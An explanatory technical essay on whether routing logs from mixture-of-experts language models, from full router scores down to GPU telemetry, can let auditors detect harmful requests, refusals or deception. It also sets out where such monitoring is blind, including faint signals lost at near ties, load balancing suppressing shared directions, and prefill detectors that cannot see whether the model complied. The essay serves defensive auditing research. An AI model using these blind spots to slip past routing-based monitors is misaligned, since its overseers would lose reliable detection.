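# Auditing expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models for safety-relevant specialization

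## How a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. In a dense model, every token uses essentially all the parameters in every layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits part of each layer into many parallel sub-networks called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token, and only those experts process it.

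Developers like the design because it saves computation. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained a dense model and an MoE model that each use 1.3 billion parameters per token. The MoE model, which has 6.9 billion parameters in total, reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the training tokens and in about half the time.

Routing matters to auditors because the router's choices are discrete and easy to record. If requests for dangerous knowledge, refusals, or deceptive answers went to particular experts, an auditor could learn something about what the model is doing from a list of expert numbers, with very little work and without reading the conversation or decoding the model's internal activations. Whether this could work depends first on exactly what the router does.

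### One layer, step by step

Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's position, and the feed-forward part then transforms each position separately. An MoE layer changes only the feed-forward part, so attention has already added some context to each position before the router acts.

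At that point a vector called the hidden state, $h$, represents the token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write out what happens next. The router is a matrix $P$ with one row per expert, and multiplying it by the hidden state gives every expert a score:

$$g = Ph$$

These scores are the router logits. The layer keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-k selection), converts scores into positive weights $s_e$, and adds up the outputs of the chosen experts:

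$$\text{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} s_e \, \text{FFN}_e(h)$$

Here $\text{FFN}_e$ is expert $e$, an ordinary feed-forward network. The router is one linear map, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores. No term in these formulas explicitly represents topics or intentions.

The model gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, has 24 layers, 32 experts per layer and a hidden state of 2,880 numbers for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). When the model processes the token "apple", the first layer's router turns those 2,880 numbers into 32 scores, one per expert. If the four highest scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the model applies a softmax to those four alone (it exponentiates each score, then divides by the total), which gives weights of 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. It doesn't run the other 28 experts. The four chosen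 experts each transform the hidden state, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs back to it. The second layer has its own router and its own 32 experts, and its expert 7 has no special relation to expert 7 in the first layer. After all 24 layers, "apple" has passed through 96 of the model's 768 experts.

Those 96 choices can change with the word's context. Wang and colleagues ran "apple" through gpt-oss-20b in an everyday context and again in a coding context. The two runs used largely the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. An entry from a later layer can therefore carry information about the surrounding text as well as the word, and an auditor would need that information.

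Two older open models that appear often in routing research, OLMoE and Mixtral, differ in the number and size of their experts. Mixtral has a few large experts (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*), while OLMoE has many small ones.

| | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 16 | 32 |
| Size of hidden state | 2,880 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Experts per layer | 32 | 64 | 8 |
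| Experts chosen per token | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Total / active parameters | 20.9B / 3.6B | 6.9B / 1.3B | 47B / 13B |
| Possible sets of experts per layer | 35,960 | about 4.4 billion | 28 |
| Choices per token, all layers | 96 | 128 | 64 |

The number of possible expert sets limits how much an auditor can learn about a token from its routing. One layer of Mixtral can route a token to only 28 different sets, which gives at most about 5 bits of information about that token, while a layer of OLMoE could in principle give about 32. Mixtral's experts are also much larger. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) lists 176 million parameters for one Mixtral expert and 6.3 million for one in OLMoE, so finding that a single expert matters for refusal would be much more surprising in OLMoE.

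A smaller difference is in how the models compute the weights. Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b apply the softmax only to the selected experts' scores, so the weights add up to 1. OLMoE applies it to all 64 scores and then keeps eight, so its weights add up to less than 1, by an amount that depends on the unselected experts' scores. A log of OLMoE's weights therefore contains some information about the experts that the router didn't select.

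### Shared experts and load balancing

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. The idea comes from DeepSeek's DeepSeekMoE design. According to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the shared expert handles the common knowledge that all tokens need, so the routed experts have less to duplicate. If refusal depended mainly on a shared expert, an auditor could see the same list of selected experts for a refused request and a granted one.

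Developers disagree about whether shared experts help. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a model that picks 4 of 32 experts with one that picks 3 of 31 and always runs one shared expert. The model with the shared expert did slightly worse, and they point out that it has only 4,495 possible expert combinations per layer, compared with 35,960 for the other. OLMoE has no shared expert. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B also have none, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two per layer.

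Load balancing is close to universal. Without it, routers tend to collapse onto a few favourites. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without balancing, its first layer initially sent every token to the same expert. A second expert later picked up some of the traffic, and the other six stayed almost unused. The standard remedy is an extra penalty during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LB} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

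$N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is that expert's share of the routing probability. If each token goes to one expert, the penalty is 1 when all experts are used equally and $N$ when one expert receives all the tokens and all the routing probability. OLMoE's training adds this penalty with a weight of 0.01.

Several newer models balance expert use mainly through a correction bias, a number attached to each expert that training raises when the expert is underused and lowers when it is overused. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how this works in Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model from July 2026. Its router adds the bias to each expert's score when selecting experts but leaves it out when computing their weights. An expert can therefore be selected over another with a higher score, so an auditor who had the scores but not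 the biases could not always work out which experts ran.

Load balancing also makes it less likely that an audit will find an expert that handles only refusals. With perfectly even use, each expert in gpt-oss-20b would handle 4/32 of all tokens, or 12.5%. Refusals are presumably a far smaller share of training tokens, so an expert that handled only refusals would be mostly idle, which the balancing penalty discourages. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that forcing equal use may keep experts from specializing by domain at all. An expert could still be important for refusal, but it would almost certainly have other functions as well.

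### Prefill and generation

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. During generation, it writes the answer one token at a time, passing each new token back through the layers and routers to produce the next.

A prefill log covers the user's text and any developer instructions that precede it, and it is complete before the first word of the answer appears. A generation log covers the model's own words, including any written reasoning before the final answer. Refusals and lies are part of the model's output, so the most direct routing evidence for them would be in the generation log. The prefill log is also relevant, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from its processing of the last prompt token.

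Expert use during prefill, when the model processes the prompt, may not predict expert use during generation. Wang and colleagues compared the two phases in Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned MoE model, using pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the concept to explain or the language to answer in. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair during prefill. During generation, some pairs stayed similar and others diverged sharply, and prefill gave no indication of which would happen. The test covers only a handful of prompt pairs on one model, but it is a good reason to check which phase a study logged before applying its result to the other.

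### Four records an auditor might get

"Routing data" can mean several things, and they contain different amounts of information. From most to least detailed:

- Full router logits give the score of every expert for each token at each layer. For gpt-oss-20b that is 768 numbers per token. They show near misses, such as an expert that came fifth by a hair.
- Expert identities per token give only the winners, 96 numbers per token in gpt-oss-20b. The near misses are gone, but the order of the tokens is still there.
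- Expert counts per request give the number of tokens that each expert handled. Word order disappears, along with any way to tell which token went where.
- Hardware telemetry gives measurements from the GPU, such as thread counts, from which an auditor can infer the expert counts without touching the model's software.

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteScan*, define the counts formally. For expert $i$ in a given layer, with $S_t$ the set of experts chosen for token $t$ and $T$ tokens in the prompt,

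$$\ell_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[i \in S_t]$$

where the indicator is 1 if expert $i$ is in the set and 0 otherwise. Across a layer the counts always add up to $T \times k$, so the total reflects only the length of the prompt and the useful signal is in how the counts spread over the experts.

Telemetry measures expert routing indirectly, so Lv and colleagues checked it against software logs. They ran OLMoE on one GPU and compared the number of tokens sent to each expert with the number of threads the GPU launched for that expert. Thread counts rose linearly with token counts, so on that setup, at least, they are a good substitute. Thread counts don't show which experts were nearly selected or the order of tokens, so a detector that relies on either would not work with telemetry. The richer records it needs would also expose more of the user's text, which is a privacy reason to prefer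 telemetry.

### Which production models are mixtures of experts

Many of the largest open-weight models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, according to their developers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of 896 experts at a time. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion active parameters. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, all but one of them MoE, so choosing 16 experts in each of the 92 MoE layers amounts to 1,472 routing choices for each token.

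DeepSeek (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, has one shared expert and 384 routed experts per layer. The smaller V4-Flash has 256 routed experts per layer. Both models activate six routed experts per token. In their first three MoE layers, a fixed hash function picks the experts from the token's ID number alone. Routing logs from those layers therefore encode the text coarsely and contain no information about context or how the model represents the text.

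South Korea's government-backed A.X K2 routes each token to 8 of 256 experts plus a shared one, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Google's open Gemma 4 family includes both MoE and dense models. The *Gemma 4 31B* model card lists a 26B version as MoE, and Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, reports that this version uses 8 of 128 routed experts plus a shared one, while the 31B version is dense.

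Less public information is available about the architecture of closed models. Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 are mixtures of experts, but this does not establish that Gemini 4 is one. OpenAI and Anthropic generally do not disclose the architecture of their closed models, and in 2024 Muennighoff and colleagues could describe GPT-4 only as "reportedly" an MoE model. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an exception because its weights are public.

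Anyone with enough hardware can audit an open-weight model by logging its routing, but an outsider needs the developer's help to audit a closed model and may not even know whether it has a router. There is also a gap in scale between the models researchers can easily study and those companies deploy. Kimi K3, for example, has 28 times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b.

### Receiving, causing and predicting

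Discussions of "safety experts" tend to conflate three claims: that experts receive different tokens, that an expert causes a behaviour, and that routing predicts a behaviour. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

Feeding a model different kinds of text and counting how often the router picks each expert can show that experts receive different inputs. Jiang and colleagues did this with Mixtral and found almost the same distribution of experts for physics and computer science papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. But the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did indentation, which suggests that the experts differed mostly by syntax. Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in wording and format too, so a difference in routing between them may reflect those features rather than harmfulness. A fair comparison needs matched pairs, in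 which a harmful prompt and a benign one share topic and phrasing as far as possible. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) look for the features of the hidden state that best predict when the router picks a given expert. Like counting, this gives evidence about an expert's inputs but doesn't show whether its output affects the answer.

To show that an expert causes a behaviour such as refusal, a researcher has to switch off or alter the expert and measure whether the behaviour changes more than it does after the same treatment of a comparable expert, ideally one in the same layer that handles about as many tokens. Without that comparison, a drop in refusals might only mean that the intervention damaged the model. The result can also depend on how the expert is switched off. If the researcher blocks it before the router selects experts, the next-ranked expert takes its place and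 may do much the same job. If the researcher instead sets its output to zero after selection, no other expert replaces it.

A predictor does not need to identify a responsible expert, but it must work on cases it has never seen. Lv and colleagues trained a linear detector on telemetry and tested it on kinds of harmful request that were absent from its training data. It reached an AUROC above 0.91, meaning that it scored a random harmful request above a random benign one more than 91% of the time. This strong result does not require a causal expert, because a harmful request can leave a recognizable pattern across hundreds of experts that each have little effect on what the model does next. The detector makes a prediction only about the request. Its telemetry comes from prefill, before the model writes anything, so a high score does not tell the auditor whether the model went on to refuse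 or comply.

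## What theory predicts routing can reveal

Because the router is a linear map of the hidden state, Wang and colleagues argue that expert specialization comes from how a model arranges its hidden states, not from the routing mechanism. If they are right, an auditor can learn about refusal or deception from a routing log only when those behaviors change the hidden state in a direction that affects the router's scores.

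### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Their Proposition 1 limits how far apart the router logits of two tokens, $i$ and $j$, can be:

$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\|_2 \le \|P\Pi_r\|_2 \, \|\Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\|_2 + \|P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i - h_j)\|_2$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' score lists. On the right, $\Pi_r$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the $r$ directions that account for most of the size of the hidden states. Singular value decomposition of many tokens' hidden states gives these directions.

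- $\|P\Pi_r\|_2$ is the most by which the router can stretch a vector that lies in the main directions.
- $\|\Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\|_2$ is the distance between the two hidden states, counting only the main directions.
- The last term is the residual, meaning the effect on the scores of any difference in the minor directions.

If the stretch is 2, the distance 0.1 and the residual 0.01, the two lists of scores can differ by at most 0.21. The proof splits the difference between the hidden states into its main and minor parts and applies the triangle inequality. The bound is most informative when the residual is small. Wang and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with $r$ = 1,200, the minor directions held almost none of the difference between tokens.

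Proposition 1 proves that hidden-state similarity is sufficient to explain similar expert usage, but not that it is necessary, although the paper's abstract calls it "both necessary and sufficient". Close hidden states must get close scores, but distant ones may too, as Wang and colleagues observed in five trained models.

A probe can find a property in the hidden state that has no effect on which experts run. Adding the same amount to all 32 of gpt-oss-20b's router scores doesn't change their ranking, so the choice of experts depends on at most 31 independent combinations of the hidden state's 2,880 numbers. Changes along the other 2,849 directions don't affect that layer's routing. A random direction would have only about 10% of its length in the part of the space that affects routing. The direction for "this request is harmful", if a model has one, isn't random, and training may have made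 the router more or less sensitive to it.

### From scores to choices

Proposition 1 is about scores, but most routing logs record only which experts were chosen. In *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) work out how the ranking step divides the space of hidden states. The hidden states that go to a given set of $k$ experts form one convex region, so any point between two of them goes to the same set. But each expert belongs to many sets, so the hidden states that go to it form a union of these convex regions, and that union need not be convex.

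In a layer that picks two of three experts, the same expert can process two hidden states but not the one halfway between them. For example, a hidden state with the scores (1, 2.2, 0) goes to experts 1 and 2, and one with the scores (1, 0, 2.2) goes to experts 1 and 3. Because the router is linear, the hidden state halfway between them gets (1, 1.1, 1.1) and goes to experts 2 and 3. The hidden states logged under expert 1 can therefore have little in common.

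Ranking experts by score also discards the magnitude of the hidden state. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, point out that when a router picks one expert, multiplying the hidden state by any positive number doesn't change which expert it picks. The same is true when the router picks several, provided it adds no bias to the scores.

Near ties complicate this further. In the earlier "apple" example, the fourth-highest score was 0.5. If the fifth were 0.49, a relative shift of just over 0.01 would swap the fourth expert for another. Lasy and colleagues use the term "routing margin" for the gap between an expert's score and the score it has to beat. A faint signal can change the log only on tokens with small margins. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions in some maths text, the top-ranked expert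 mostly stayed the same, but more than 40% of tokens got a different sixth-ranked expert. If intent is a faint signal, the lower-ranked choices are a sensible place to look for it, but they are also the least reliable entries in the log. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, note that near ties can flip because of rounding or small differences between GPU runs.

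### A toy case with a topic and an intent

Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, $(x, y)$. The topic is $x$, positive for chemistry and negative for cooking. The intent is $y$, which is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a benign one. The layer routes each hidden state to one of two experts.

If the router's rows are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the scores are $x$ and $-x$, so every chemistry token goes to expert 1 and every cooking token goes to expert 2. Intent never affects the choice, even though a probe that reads $y$ from the hidden state identifies intent correctly every time.

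Now let the rows be (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), so that expert 1 gets the score $x + 0.1y$ and expert 2 gets its negative. A clear chemistry token with $x$ = 0.5 gives expert 1 a score of 0.6 if the request is harmful and 0.4 if it is benign, so expert 1 is selected both times. A token with $x$ = 0.05 gives expert 1 a score of 0.15 or −0.05, so expert 1 is selected if the request is harmful and expert 2 if it is benign. Intent changes which expert is selected only when $|x|$ is below $0.1|y|$, but each expert's score always shifts by 0.2 between harmful and benign requests.

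How useful this is to an auditor depends on what else varies. Let $x$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1 for harmful and benign tokens alike. With the second router, 55% of harmful tokens and 45% of benign ones go to expert 1. The best possible detectors for a single token then have these AUROCs:

| What the auditor records | Rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | Rows (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen expert | 0.50 | 0.55 |
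| Both router logits | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Hidden state | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The logits do only slightly better than the choices because the auditor doesn't know the topic. A score of 0.4 could come from a benign token with $x$ = 0.5 or a harmful one with $x$ = 0.3. A researcher who compares matched pairs holds the topic fixed and can easily see the shift of 0.2. A monitor in deployment gets one request at a time, with no matched benign request for comparison, so even a routing difference that is perfectly consistent across matched pairs may be of little use for detection.

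Longer requests can be much easier to classify from routing. If a request had 100 tokens with independent topics, the share routed to expert 1 would separate harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of about 0.92, even though neither expert has anything to do with harm. If all 100 tokens had the same topic value, the extra tokens would add no information. Real requests presumably fall in between. The detector that Lv and colleagues built on expert loads could be relying on many small routing differences of this kind.

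### Load balancing hides what a batch has in common

Wang and colleagues also argue that load balancing affects which directions the router uses. Their Proposition 2 models each hidden state in a training batch as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$. Every token shares the vector $\mu$, while $\xi_i$ is particular to the token and averages out to zero. For a layer with $E$ experts and a batch of $N$ tokens, they use a simplified balancing loss that compares the average routing probabilities with an even split:

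$$\mathcal{L}_{bal}(P) = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}(Ph_i) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

When the logits are small, softmax is close to linear: each expert gets $1/E$ plus $1/E$ times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. Averaging over the batch cancels the individual parts $\xi_i$, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{bal}(P) \approx \frac{1}{E^2}\left\| P\mu - \overline{P\mu}\,\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

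where $\overline{P\mu}$ is the average of the scores in $P\mu$. The loss is lowest when $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score. An equal addition can't change the ranking, so the shared direction no longer affects routing.

In the toy case, if every request in a batch is harmful, the rows (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) send 55% of the tokens to expert 1, and the loss penalizes this imbalance. Changing the rows to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would fix it. Changing them to (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) would too, because intent then shifts both scores equally. With this second replacement, the chosen expert reveals nothing about intent, but the two raw scores sum to $0.2y$, which reveals it exactly. The softmax weights lose this information, so an auditor who can log scores should log them before the softmax.

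The proof assumes small logits and a router trained only for balance. Real training adds the balancing loss to the main task of predicting text, so Wang and colleagues expect the router to weaken shared directions rather than erase them. They found this weakening in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but not in Moonlight or Trinity Mini, which were trained without a balancing loss. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Moonlight and Trinity Mini were also trained with the Muon optimizer instead of AdamW, which itself changes the geometry of the hidden states.

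What counts as shared depends on the batch. Harmful requests are presumably rare in a large, varied batch, so Proposition 2 gives no particular reason to expect the router to ignore harmfulness. But *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most open-source training frameworks compute the balancing loss within a micro-batch, the handful of sequences that one GPU handles at a time. If those sequences are all computer code, the loss pushes the router to spread code over every expert. Qiu and colleagues found almost no specialization by domain in the models they trained with micro-batch balancing. When they balanced over the whole batch instead, experts specialized by domain and the models predicted text better.

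Wang and colleagues also tested whether the larger batch helped because it had more tokens or more varied ones. They computed the loss on a random sample of the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.041, compared with 8.038 for the whole batch and 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches, so variety accounts for nearly all of the gain. They suggest that Proposition 2 may explain the result, because the shared direction keeps changing in small batches, which prevents the router from converging on informative directions.

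Suppose a developer teaches a model to refuse late in training, while keeping a balancing loss that covers only a few refusals at a time. By the same reasoning, the router would learn to ignore whatever those refusals have in common. This is an inference from the proposition, and checking it would require training details that developers rarely publish.

### How much a log can hold

Expert counts are a function of the chosen experts, the chosen experts are a function of the logits, and the logits are a function of the hidden states. Information about intent, $Y$, can get lost at each of these steps but can't be added. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

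$$I(Y; \text{counts}) \le I(Y; \text{experts}) \le I(Y; \text{logits}) \le I(Y; \text{hidden states})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity gives about another. The hidden states are a function of the text and the model's weights, so a routing log can't contain more information about a user's intent than the conversation does. The case for using a routing log must therefore rest on cost, privacy, or the difficult text processing the model has already done.

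The inequality applies to the best possible detector for each record, and actual detectors are much worse. A classifier trained on routing could therefore beat a linear probe without contradicting the inequality. For instance, the usual probe reads one layer, while a routing log covers all of them, and a property that doesn't affect routing at layer 5 may affect it at layer 12.

An audit is limited by how strongly the router's scores depend on the property of interest, not by how many bits routing can carry. The number of possible expert sets limits routing to $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ bits per layer, which Nuriyev and Kulp add up over the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b to get about 363 bits per token. They estimate that the model's actual choices carry no more than 206 bits, and the true figure is lower because layers partly repeat each other. The hidden state at a single layer takes up 46,080 bits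 at 16 bits per number, but a single bit is enough to record whether a request is harmful. In the toy case, the choice of expert carries one full bit, nearly all of it about topic and only 0.007 bits about intent.

### Why one expert may handle unrelated things

Load balancing makes it unlikely that any expert handles only refusals. Lasy and colleagues also give reasons to expect individual experts to handle unrelated kinds of input. The first is that text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so some experts must handle several.

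Counting alone doesn't determine which micro-domains share an expert. Under what Lasy and colleagues call the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert handles related micro-domains, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, and an auditor could fairly call it the medical expert. Under their alternative, the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert handles largely unrelated micro-domains. One expert they describe responds both to preprocessor directives in C code and to herbs and spices.

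There are two arguments for expecting one expert to handle unrelated features, and one concerns interference. Neural networks often store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons, which is called superposition. Sharing does little harm when two features are rarely active at once. Anatomy and diseases often appear together, so they would interfere with each other inside one expert. Spices and preprocessor directives almost never do, so one expert can learn a separate transformation for each.

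The other argument comes from load balancing. A small batch might contain only a few documents, each on one broad subject. The router then has to split each subject over many experts to keep the load even, so every expert gets pieces of many subjects. This fits what Qiu and colleagues saw with micro-batches. It is less convincing for OLMoE, which trained on batches of 4 million tokens, enough for about a thousand documents of 4,000 tokens each. The argument applies to OLMoE only if the balancing loss was computed over much smaller slices of the batch.

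Proposition 1 limits when the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis can hold. If anatomy and diseases have similar hidden states, a linear router will tend to give them similar scores, and it can separate them only by putting a lot of weight on the directions in which they differ. The hypothesis therefore needs related micro-domains to be reasonably far apart in the hidden state, at least in the directions that affect the scores. Theory can't determine whether they are. Measurements by Lasy and colleagues on gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE suggest that experts have mixed duties but retain some thematic coherence.

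If experts each serve several functions, a single entry in a routing log would be ambiguous to an auditor. A layer has far more possible sets of experts than it has experts, and Lasy and colleagues suggest that these sets, or the path a token takes through the layers, may be easier to interpret than individual experts.

### The case for cleaner experts

Chaudhari and colleagues give a reason for more optimism. A dense network runs all its neurons on every token, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature would mostly waste computation, and sharing neurons between features is more efficient. An MoE layer skips the experts it doesn't need, so giving a rare feature its own neurons wastes less computation.

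They tested this on very small networks trained to compress and reconstruct 100 artificial features. With the total number of parameters fixed, networks with more and smaller experts packed fewer features into each dimension, approaching one feature per dimension. The dense network packed in more and reconstructed the input somewhat better. But in a related experiment with 1,000 experts and ordinary random initialization, 461 experts represented no feature cleanly. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, report the same general trend in trained language models, with cleaner neurons where routing is sparser.

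Lasy and colleagues reply that this evidence concerns the inside of an expert, whereas their claim is about which tokens reach it. Both can be true, because an expert could have separate neurons for spices and preprocessor directives while the log showed the same expert number for both. Neurons this specific would help a researcher who can look inside the expert, but not an auditor who has only the log. More experts per layer should help the auditor too, since each expert would have fewer micro-domains to cover. Lasy and colleagues accept that routing becomes easier to interpret with very large numbers of experts, though they say this takes more experts than good open models typically have.

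In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a one-layer MoE transformer can send each of a set of simple factual tasks, such as naming the country a city is in, to its own expert. The proof assumes as many experts as tasks, and it doesn't show that training would find the necessary weights. In experiments on synthetic data with 20 tasks and 7 experts, the ordinary training objective produced diffuse routing, with or without load balancing. Tasks lined up clearly with experts only when Nandakumar and colleagues added a loss that trained the router to send each task to an assigned expert. Accuracy was about the same under all three objectives, so at least in this small setting, making the routing readable reduced accuracy very little.

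## What experts respond to in trained models

Researchers disagree about what experts in trained MoE models specialize in. Some report that experts divide text by domain, such as medicine or computer code. Others find that routing mostly follows individual tokens, or that experts perform narrow tasks such as closing a bracket. If experts specialize by domain, auditors might be able to tell from the routing that a conversation is about chemistry. If they specialize by task, auditors might learn something about what the model is doing. If routing follows tokens, auditors would mostly learn what they could already see in the text.

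### Topics and tokens

Early evidence on whether experts specialize by domain was mixed. Jiang and colleagues found no clear topic pattern in Mixtral in early 2024. Later that year, Muennighoff and colleagues reported that OLMoE used different experts for different domains, and DeepSeek's technical report on V3 also showed domain differences. Mixtral may be an exception. Wang and colleagues suspect that its experts stayed similar because its developers used "sparse upcycling", which starts all the experts as copies of one dense network.

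Lasy and colleagues repeated the topic test on a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, and got a result closer to Mixtral's. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal text, code and web pages. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If code makes up 10% of the corpus, an expert whose tokens are 10% code has a ratio of 1 for code, and an expert that handles only code has a ratio of 10. A few experts had high ratios for code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1 in early, middle and late layers.

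If topic explains little of the routing, the token itself may explain more. Lasy and colleagues tested this by predicting the router's choices from different kinds of information. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted selections that are right) with recall (the share of actual selections that were predicted). Predicting that an expert runs on every token would score about 0.22, because each expert handles roughly one token in eight.

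| Information used for the prediction | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Largest numbers in the hidden state | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.73 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. These features predict routing about equally well in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, but the current token predicts a good deal of OLMoE's routing and very little of gpt-oss-20b's. The dispute over tokens therefore depends partly on which model a researcher picked. A routing log from OLMoE would mostly reflect which words were in the text, while one from gpt-oss-20b would depend much more on context.

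### The same word with two meanings

Words with several meanings offer a cleaner test of how context affects routing, because the token stays the same while the meaning changes. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others. They asked each model to define the word, with a prompt that ended on that word, and counted how many experts the two occurrences shared in each layer.

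They compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that picks 8 of 256 experts, with two sizes of Mixtral, which pick 2 of 8. When a model picks $k$ of $N$ experts, two random picks share $k^2/N$ on average, or 0.25 experts for R1 and 0.5 for Mixtral. To allow for this, they rescaled the counts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

A score of 0 means chance-level overlap, and 1 means complete overlap. If two occurrences share four of R1's eight experts, the score is (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.48.

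In all three models, two uses of a word shared fewer experts when their meanings differed, with t-statistics of 12.1 for R1, 11.1 for the larger Mixtral and 7.8 for the smaller one. The gap was widest in the middle layers. Routing in Mixtral can depend on a word's meaning even though its experts don't specialize by document subject. Some of the gap may come from topic, since sentences that use a word in different senses are often about different things.

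The claim about scale is less certain. The gap was larger in R1 than in Mixtral, but R1 also has many more experts and was trained differently. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the larger number of experts could be the cause.

They also argue that R1's experts specialize in patterns of reasoning, which would be very useful to an auditor if true. They recorded R1's written reasoning over 100 steps of a simulated science game and trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states that the router reads in layer 7. Tokens that activated the same feature, such as "Wait", "bet" and "probably", mostly went to the same few experts.

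I would expect that result even if the model had no reasoning experts, because tokens that share a strong feature tend to have similar hidden states and so similar router scores. The lists of experts for different features also overlap. Expert 89 is among the most common for the features that Olson and colleagues found through "Wait", "hypothesis", "approach", "work", "consider" and "so", but the router may just select it often throughout this game.

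### A standing committee, or the same last token

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim against domain specialization in *The Illusion of Specialization*. This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who derived the bound on router scores. Their method, CommitteeAudit, compares the experts a model favours in different domains. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

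For each pair of domains, they computed the Jaccard similarity of the top experts, which is the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78, so in OLMoE most pairs of domains shared seven or eight. Random lists of eight from 64 would score about 0.07.

Wang, Xu and colleagues call the recurring experts a "standing committee". It has one to five members per layer. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. Common words such as "which", "the" and "in" often went to committee members regardless of the domain, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread across many other experts.

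Much of the overlap probably arises because they read the routing, by default, at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same words, such as "Answer:", and at that point the model is about to produce a letter whatever the subject. If these prompts did too, the test compared almost the same token in almost the same situation across all nine domains.

Their own measure of concentration points the same way. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all experts get equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert gets everything. For a single token that gives equal weight to $k$ of $E$ experts, it is $1 - k/E$. The averages over all the questions are barely higher:

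| Model | Experts chosen per token | Gini for one token, equal weights | Gini over all nine domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

So the whole benchmark appears to use hardly more experts than a single token does. In OLMoE, 12% to 20% of experts saw meaningful use, and each token already uses eight of 64, or 12.5%. A model trained with load balancing seems unlikely to process entire questions with so few experts, but the figures make sense if nearly every measurement came from the same final token.

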